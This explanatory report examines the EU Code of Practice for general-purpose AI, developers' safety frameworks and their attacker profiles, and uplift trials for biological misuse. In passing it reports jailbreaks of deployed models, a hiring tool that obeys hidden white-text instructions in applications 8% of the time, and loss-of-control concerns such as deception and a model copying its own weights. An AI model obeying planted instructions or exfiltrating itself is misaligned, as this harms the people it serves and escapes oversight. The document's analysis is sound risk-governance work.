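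Under the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a signatory first adopts a framework that describes how it manages systemic risk, as several developers had already done on their own. It then fully assesses each model before release.

### From a list of risks to a release decision

The process is easier to follow with an example. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold. (All the findings below are invented.)

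The developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. It also lists other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A risk stays on that list only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Suppose the developer notices that its model favors job applicants without career breaks. Because smaller, older models do the same, it reasonably concludes that the bias isn't a systemic risk and drops it from the list.

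For each remaining risk, the developer writes scenarios of how it could happen. For cyber offense, the developer imagines six criminals who want to extort a regional electricity company and can run existing hacking tools but can't find new software flaws.

To analyze the risk, the developer collects information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of other models on the market. It also tests its model and traces the path from the criminals' first request to the blackout. Samwald and colleagues call this "systemic risk modelling". They note that people often use the term interchangeably with "threat modelling", which they avoided because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

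The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It finds that the model raises the criminals' chance of success from 1% to 4%. If a blackout costs €200 million, the model adds an expected €6 million in damage per attempt. A less diligent developer could write "moderate" instead, since the chapter allows qualitative scores as well as numbers.

**Deciding whether the risk is acceptable.** Signatories define risk tiers in advance, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. In this example, a model at tier 1 can exploit known flaws, at tier 2 it can find new ones, and at tier 3 it can run a whole attack on its own. The developer's model reaches tier 2, so the framework requires filters and identity checks.

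The developer also needs a safety margin, in case its tests missed an ability or attackers defeat a safeguard. It can go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, or withdraw it if it is already on sale, then add safeguards and assess the risk again. These rules are firmer than NIST AI 800-1, but both let the developer choose its own tiers.

**Adding safeguards.** The filters and identity checks must hold up against jailbreaks and retraining. With both in place, the criminals' chance of success falls to 1.5%, which lowers the added harm to €1 million per attempt. The developer justifies its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report compares the risk with and without the safeguards, includes at least five random samples from each relevant test, and describes what would invalidate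 the justification.

### What signatories must find out about attackers

The code's most exact attacker profile is for model theft. Signatories have to name the attackers their security should stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state. The glossary describes these outsiders as roughly equal to "ten experienced, professional individuals in cybersecurity" who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Two developers that follow this definition will prepare for much the same attacker, as Shostack hoped.

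The requirements are looser for attacks that use the model. Signatories consider the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors to misuse the model" among the possible sources of risk. When they test the model, they must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", which means getting as much out of the model as those attackers could. The code sets no standard budget, team size or deadline for a criminal who uses the model against an electricity company.

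The comparison with existing models is also incomplete. The chapter lists market analysis and human uplift studies as example methods but requires neither. Two other rules do depend on a comparison, each with its own baseline.

Under one provision of the code of practice, a signatory can skip some duties, such as outside testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks beyond a negligible margin, and have no known difference likely to increase the risk materially. The signatory can disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. The new model is compared with a model whose risk is acceptable, not with whatever attackers could otherwise use. A model released before the code's safety and security chapter was published can serve as the reference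 without a full assessment, as long as the signatory knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The other rule exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This reflects the idea of marginal risk, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a freely available one. But the chapter doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is better at hacking and the other at biology.

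### Risks with and without a human attacker

The four named risks don't all involve an attacker.

| Named risk | Is there a human attacker? |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | In attacks, yes. The definition also covers accidents |
| Cyber offense | Yes. The definition includes lowering barriers for "malicious actors" |
| Harmful manipulation | Usually, for example a propagandist, but the definition doesn't mention one |
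| Loss of control | No. People lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model |

The last row covers the danger that NIST, NSA and CISA treated separately as control incidents. Developers look for it by checking the model itself for causes such as deception or resistance to having its goals changed. Samwald and colleagues also borrow from security here. Their definition of "insider threats" includes AI models, and signatories must guard against a model copying its own weights to another machine.

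The chapter also includes property-based assessment. It lists discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and a lack of explainability among the possible sources of systemic risk. Developers consider these as possible causes of large-scale harm, whereas the Act's rules for high-risk systems require accuracy and transparency in their own right.

### The same model in a hiring tool

Suppose a software company licenses the model, trains it a little further on past job applications, and builds a tool that ranks applicants. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifying a model doesn't automatically bring all the duties of a model provider, so the original developer normally remains responsible for meeting Article 55.

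The software company tests the tool on 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for a year of parental leave. The tool shortlists 300 of the applicants without the leave and 240 of those with it. Applicants can also hide instructions in white text on a white page, and in another test the tool follows them 8% of the time.

| Issue | Assessment of the model | Assessment of the hiring tool |
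|---|---|---|
| Help for criminals who attack an electricity company | Raises their chance of success from 1% to 4% before safeguards | Not examined |
| Bias against career breaks | Noticed, then dropped as not systemic | A fifth fewer shortlisted |
| Hidden instructions | Examined only as a way around the safeguards | Obeyed 8% of the time |
| Recruiters who ask about plans to have children | Not examined | Evaluated as foreseeable misuse |
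| Whether recruiters can overrule the ranking | Not examined | Tested under human oversight |

Neither assessment could replace the other, but some findings pass from the developer to the software company. Under Article 53, the developer must give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand the model's "capabilities and limitations" and to meet their own duties. This documentation should cover the bias and the hidden instructions, although the developer can protect trade secrets. Most of the cyber scenario would be useless to a recruiter. The full risk report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

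Less information flows back to the developer, since Articles 53 and 55 don't oblige the software company to tell it what its tests found. Signatories of the code have to watch for problems after release, for instance by collecting users' feedback, and must make it easier for companies that use their model to report serious incidents. If the tool's bias later leads to a breach of people's fundamental rights, the developer must report it within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. A worrying test result before the tool goes on sale wouldn't have to be reported under that rule.

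Under the amended Article 75, a national authority that can't get the information it needs about the underlying model can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. If the model's developer had also built the hiring tool, the AI Office alone would supervise both. It would then have both assessments, which probably gives the best chance that someone will compare them.

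### Signatories, enforcement and the new dates

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had announced before the first signatures that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models, isn't on the list either. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how they do so.

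The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for uses listed in Annex III, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page gives the dates for both groups of high-risk systems.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
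| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over those models |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on sexual images of children and intimate images without consent |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring (previously August 2, 2026) |
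| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (previously August 2, 2027) |

The AI Office can now demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate (2026). The European Commission has said that its oversight of companies that signed the code will focus on whether they follow it.

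The delay has reversed the usual order of the two methods. The developer of the model inside the hiring tool already has to write scenarios about extortionists. Until December 2027, a company can sell the tool itself in the EU without meeting Articles 9 to 15, although laws against discrimination still apply.

### How much a scenario has to contain

A developer could satisfy the scenario requirement with very little, even though companies have attacked the EU's digital rules in general as too burdensome, as Andrews reports for the privacy association IAPP. The requirement is one sentence long and calls for "appropriate" scenarios, including in their number and level of detail. The glossary adds only that a scenario is a situation in which a systemic risk might materialize. A signatory could write "criminals use the model to attack infrastructure" and claim to have met the requirement.

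Samwald and colleagues' text defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and it requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods when they build on their scenarios. In testing, signatories must also match the attackers' ability to get dangerous help from the model. This requires knowing how skilled the attackers are, so the testing rules in effect require a scenario to specify the attackers' skill, but not their money, their deadline, or what they could do without the model.

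A fixed template would close that gap but might soon become outdated. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They ask the AI Office for continuing guidance and suggest a review about every two years. That guidance could include standard profiles for misuse, like the one the chapter already has for theft.

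Much then depends on whether the officials who read the reports notice when a scenario leaves out the attacker. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they drafted the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, each official will have more scenarios to check and less time for each.

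## Attackers described in developers' safety frameworks

The safety frameworks that the EU code requires of its signatories had already become common among large developers after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They consist largely of capability thresholds, the stated levels of dangerous ability that call for safeguards. A complete threshold has three parts:

**if the model can help [this attacker] cause [this harm], the developer needs [these safeguards]**

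The attacker named in a threshold affects when a developer must add safeguards. In the coding-assistant example, the model raised a beginner's chance of success by 10 percentage points and a practiced crew's by 4. A developer that had promised safeguards once a beginner gains 5 points would have to act. If it had made the same promise about practiced crews, it could release the assistant unchanged, even though the crew's smaller gain added far more expected damage. Real thresholds use phrases like "significantly help" instead of points, so the level that triggers safeguards depends heavily on how the developer describes the attacker.

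### The attackers in six policies

The table compares how six developers describe attackers. The first row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2. The other rows come from Zhang, who collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' policies as of April 21, 2026. Zhang's paper is a master's capstone from Tsinghua University, but it quotes the policies with page numbers, so readers can check the quotations.

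| Policy | Chemical and biological attackers | Cyber attackers | Money, staff or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree; a "well-resourced team" | None | For the team, millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background; an expert | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers | None |
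| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" | No figures |
| Meta, April 2026 | From small cells of low or moderate skill to a well-resourced group of high skill | None, but the yardstick is work that takes human expert teams a month or more | No figures for attackers |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | A medium-skilled actor, for example with a science education; an expert with a PhD-level education | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" | No figures |
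| Amazon, February 2025 | "A non-subject matter expert" | A moderately skilled actor, for example with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations | None |

Eight of the twelve policies, these six and those of G42 and Magic, describe an attacker in some way. The policies of Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI don't. Magic, a coding startup, gave the most exact description in 2024. Its attacker is as able as a talented computer-science undergraduate, spends three months and $1 million on computing, and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester could design an experiment around that description. The terms "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" are much less useful to a tester, because the policies rarely explain what separates low skill from medium or how much money counts as well-resourced.

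The same companies promise realistic tests. Meta wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries" and to consider their budgets and access to laboratories. OpenAI aims for the high end of what attackers could get out of a model. Zhang objects that nobody can check whether a test is realistic until the developer has specified the attacker. This seems right, although a company could keep its policy general and specify the attacker in each test report. Zhang's survey of policies would miss this.

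Developers that publish their models' weights have the most reason to be specific about attackers, since they can't correct a mistake after release. Yet Zhang finds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not disclosed which attackers they have in mind.

### Anthropic's well-resourced team

Anthropic has revised its policy three times since Zhang's survey, and a footnote now defines the strongest biological attacker it considers. This attacker is a well-resourced team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programs. A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it lets such a team do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The threshold covers only weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

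According to another footnote, the baseline meant by "otherwise" is, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This keeps the baseline from drifting, as it would if each model were compared with its latest rivals.

The attacker described in Anthropic's framework has changed over time. The higher weapons threshold introduced in March 2025 concerned help for "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). By April 2026, according to Zhang, the example was a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Anthropic changed the threshold again in May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". Such changes can matter because a model that supplies only scientific advice could be enough for a state program, which may have its own laboratories and no police to hide from, but not for a private team.

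### Filling in an attacker profile

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes. The table applies them to the cyber attacker in Amazon's safety framework. The right-hand column contains invented details that would complete the profile.

| Attribute | What Amazon's description provides | One way to complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | "Moderately skilled" | Can edit existing hacking tools and write good prompts, but can't retrain a model |
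| Prior domain knowledge | Undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations | Two courses in network security, no experience of real attacks |
| Organizational capacity | An individual, as an example | Works alone |
| Operational infrastructure | Nothing | A laptop and two rented servers |
| Financial capacity | Nothing | $5,000 |
| Time horizon | Nothing | Ten weeks of evenings |

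The added details affect how a developer should score its tests. Zhang gives the example of deciding whether a model passes if it succeeds once in 5 tries or once in 100. Suppose each try costs $50 in computing, so this attacker can afford 100. A model that succeeds in 3% of independent tries has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 tries and a 95% chance in 100. A developer that stopped at 5 would probably see no successes and wrongly call the model safe against this attacker.

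The six attributes leave out the attacker's goal, so a profile should state that separately.

RAND, an American research organization, takes a different approach in its work on the theft of model weights. It bundles the attributes into five tiers, which Zhang summarizes:

1. amateurs
2. professionals who seize an opportunity
3. organized cybercriminals, and insiders
4. institutions with leading hacking abilities, on a routine operation
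5. the very best of those institutions, on an operation they consider a top priority

The second tier, as Zhang quotes it, consists of one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. The student in the completed profile has a similar budget but less skill, and a rich amateur wouldn't fit any tier well. Separate attributes can describe both of them, but they allow many more combinations. If each of the six attributes had four levels, there would be 4,096 possible attackers, so a developer would still need a short list like the one Shostack recommended.

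Google DeepMind uses RAND's tiers to decide how well to protect its weights. It argues that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with chemical or biological weapons are unlikely to have a third-tier group's skill at stealing it. This is a sensible use of an attacker profile, but the thief and the weapon maker may be different people. A crime syndicate could steal the weights and sell them to someone who lacks the skill to steal them.

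A shared set of attributes would also make tests by different organizations easier to compare. Zhang gives the example of agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social records. The correlations between six agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in which attributes they considered accounted for 38% of the divergence.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI. They derived 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

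They divide risk identification into classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones, and risk modeling, which means working out how a risk leads to harm.

| Dimension | Median score | Score for a company with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including risk modeling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

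Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The right-hand column is more useful than the ranking because it shows what companies could achieve by copying one another. Doing so would nearly triple the median score for risk identification but still leave it below 50%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, as aviation has had decades to develop its practices.

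The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. They also involve judgment, but the reasoning is published, which makes them easy to challenge. Anthropic's score of 34% predates February 2026, when the company completely rewrote its policy.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't tell why a developer set its threshold where it did, even though the developer may describe an attacker in detail and promise safeguards once a model helps that attacker.

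### One model for two groups of users

Most of these policies tie safeguards to what a model can do. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. It splits each risk into three parts: the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. A developer can therefore lower a risk without changing the model, for example by limiting who may use it. The framework also sets red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings.

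In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for everyone, but a weaker model answered questions on certain risky topics, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The November 2026 versions keep this arrangement, and organizations can apply for Mythos through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

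Testing only the underlying model would produce one set of results for both products, even though an attacker faces a different obstacle in each.

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | Organizations that Anthropic has approved |
| Main obstacle for an attacker | The safeguards | The approval process |
| How an attacker might get past it | A jailbreak | A false application, a stolen account or an insider |

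Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals try to jailbreak Fable and 1% succeed, while 10 groups try to get hold of an approved organization's Mythos account and 20% succeed. Ten attackers then have the full model through Fable and two have it through Mythos. But groups that can infiltrate a vetted company are probably more dangerous. If each does 20 times as much damage as a criminal who jailbreaks Fable, Mythos accounts for four times as much harm as Fable, despite having far fewer users.

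Both obstacles have had problems. A jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the models returned on July 1, 2026 with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That rate is strong protection against a casual user, but the filter may not stop someone who can keep opening new accounts.

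Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal for the company's own testers to find more serious jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The company wanted to stay ahead of even state-sponsored attackers with large teams. It met the goal in October 2026 with an automated system for attacking its biological-weapons filters. Outperforming several hundred bounty participants is a clear, checkable standard, but it is only indirect evidence that Anthropic could stay ahead of a state's full-time team.

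Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For less advanced weapons, the recommendations in Anthropic's policy cover people who use its products or steal its weights. The policy mentions contractors and other insiders only at the much higher threshold for automated research. A contractor with unfiltered access fits neither description in the weapons recommendations, so a developer could follow the weapons threshold's wording closely and still overlook this person.

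The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, although cybersecurity was a main reason for separating Fable from Mythos. Its four thresholds cover less advanced weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Anthropic notes that the policy is only one part of its approach to safety, and the company evidently considered hackers when it restricted Mythos. But it had not committed in advance to a description of those hackers or to the level of help to them that would make restricting the model necessary.

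### Thresholds that are hard to rule out

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to show that the model is below the relevant threshold, which is getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. As Zhang reports, the company warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. It concluded that the model was below that threshold but called the necessary assessments more subjective than it would like.

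That month, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons that tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", in remarks that Zhang quotes. MIRI had raised a similar doubt about capability tests in its comments on NIST's draft.

Developers can find plenty of people with undergraduate degrees to play a novice attacker in tests, but they can't easily recruit world-leading weapons specialists to play a highly skilled one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* criticizes the tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 on this point. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but the human tests behind that judgment may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three commenting on chemical weapons.

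A small panel of experts can rule out little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose experts independently judge whether a model could replace a specialist, and a share *p* of all such experts would say yes. The chance that *n* experts all say no is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With three experts, this chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches 63%, so three negative answers are compatible with most experts saying yes. With ten experts, that threshold falls to 26%. Experts on real panels also share methods and information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

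The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the test results. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These two statements are consistent because the threshold requires the model to replace a scarce specialist, not just to help. The threshold for less advanced weapons requires only significant help. If Anthropic had applied that standard to novel weapons, Mythos 5 would apparently have met it.

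A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can treat it as crossed, accept that the model appears to be below it, or add safeguards without deciding. Anthropic came close to the third option with Fable 5.1. It held its judgment on novel weapons "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards from Fable 5. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In both cases uncertainty led to precautions, as it should when tests can no longer settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

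### Clauses about rivals' releases

Some frameworks let a developer take its competitors into account. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

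Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Its current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic also makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do.

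| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All relevant rivals can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
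| Rivals are close behind and have weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though Anthropic may still choose to |

Both promises to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model could become more useful to weapon makers without triggering either one, although Anthropic separately plans to maintain its existing safeguards against such misuse.

The case for these clauses is that one company can't control the total risk. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a leading company can do more to move others toward better practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another justification,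 that the old policy created perverse incentives, since a company that must halt whenever it finds a model too dangerous has a reason not to look hard for danger.

Critics answer that a promise that lapses under competition is of little use, because that is when people need it most. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about how firm those promises had been. One pointed out that earlier writing on such policies had discussed escape clauses, while another thought it would be odd to read a pledge to delay as applying only if everyone else delayed too. Stelling and colleagues worry that companies that measure risk against one another can all lower their standards together.

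Anthropic's procedure provides some protection against this. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on the argument that its own models add relatively little to it, the company must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that helps govern the company must approve the report. Outsiders would know that Anthropic had used the argument but would have no power to reject it.

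Whether a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards should depend on which attacker the threshold describes. If the rival sells access only to vetted companies, a lone student can't use its model, so relaxing safeguards would still give the student something new. If the rival's model is open to everyone but runs on the rival's own servers, the rival may strengthen its filters later, and the developer that relaxed its safeguards would become the easier source of help. The case for relaxing safeguards is strongest when the rival has published its model's weights, because no one can then take the model away from attackers.

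Comparable test scores don't prove that attackers would gain nothing from a new model. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it compared the model with others on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 and about the same as open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

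A developer can also act more strictly than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy explicitly allows such a pause even when none of the promises about competitors apply. But because the pause was voluntary, Anthropic can end it whether or not its safeguards would stop the attackers its policy describes.

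## Trials that measure what a model adds for a chosen attacker

If a capability threshold refers to a novice or an expert team, the developer must find out how much the model helps such people. The most direct way is an uplift trial, in which researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker, give a random half of them access to the model, and set everyone the same tasks. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of the model's marginal uplift. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be more persistent or better informed, and researchers could mistake those advantages for the model's help.

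*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It tested whether models help people do laboratory work, whereas earlier biosecurity studies, including those that RAND and OpenAI published in 2024, had mostly tested whether models help people find information or write plans.

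### The attacker behind the trial's rules

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to the control group and 77 to the model group.

The control group could use search engines, textbooks, videos and discussion forums, but not AI. The model group could use all of these as well as current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

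All participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

These rules amount to an attacker profile. The table sorts them by the six attributes that Zhang proposed for describing attackers.

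| Attribute | Rule in the trial | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Four hours of training in the use of models, and no safety classifiers | An ordinary user who somehow has an unfiltered model |
| Prior domain knowledge | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | A novice |
| Organizational capacity | No emails, chats or forum posts asking for help | Works alone |
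| Operational infrastructure | A fully equipped laboratory | Already has the equipment |
| Financial capacity | Free materials | Doesn't have to buy anything |
| Time horizon | 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks, with no study at home | Has 156 hours |

Participants therefore had a student's skills and an institute's laboratory, which would be an unusual combination. The design still suits its purpose, because Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can replace hands-on training, and a participant's failure for lack of a freezer would not have helped answer that. But the trial can't estimate how often a novice who starts without a laboratory would succeed. Other rules made the work harder than it might be in reality, where an attacker could study at night or ask strangers for advice.

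The control group's tools also reflect an assumption about what an attacker would have without the model being tested. Banning AI assumes the attacker would have none, which suits a trial of what models add in total. A developer deciding whether to release one more model would learn more from a control group that can use the best model already available.

### What the laboratory trial found

Access to models did not raise the completion rate for the core tasks. The only difference that came close to statistical significance was in cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing.

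| Outcome | Control group | Model group | Measured uplift | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | −1.4 points | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 points | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | +17.2 points | 0.025 |

P is the probability of a result at least this favorable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when P is below 0.05. The result in the last row is significant, but it leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so the groups being compared are no longer purely random. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. Still, the model group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so it is plausible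 that the models helped somewhat with that task.

Nine successes in total are too few to settle the main question. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the control group's rate is held at 6.6%, the data are compatible with a success rate from 1.6% to 17% for people with models. In the earlier example, a developer promised safeguards once a beginner gained 5 percentage points. This trial couldn't show that a model was below that threshold, even though the measured uplift was negative.

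Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. When they split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These analyses suggest a modest benefit that the main outcome did not show, but they deserve less confidence than the main result because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

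### How many participants a trial needs

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, a trial has a 90% chance of finding a significant result if the gap is that large. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. With a control group success rate of only 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a success rate of about 12% with models.

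A common rule of thumb shows how the required number depends on the attacker. For an 80% chance of detecting an uplift *d* when the average success rate of the two groups is *p*, each group needs about

**n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²**

For the beginner with the coding assistant (2% without it, 12% with it), the average is 7% and the uplift is 0.10, so each group needs about 104 people. For the practiced crew (60% without it, 64% with it), each group needs 2,356 crews of five, so the whole trial would need more than 23,000 skilled hackers.

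Trials work best for novices, who are easy to find and may gain a lot from a model. But a model's help leads to far more damage when it goes to an expert crew than to a beginner. For experts, developers will have to rely on other evidence, and they shouldn't treat a small trial that finds no effect as reassurance.

### Novices who answered questions instead

A second study from 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems that they could solve at a computer. (This is not the Zhang who proposed the six attributes.) The researchers came from Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies data for them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley.

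Ten people with backgrounds in fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the web. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming skills worked on longer problems, each staying in one group. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems.

Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or by a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the probability. Results also varied widely around the average.

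| Problem set | Web only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
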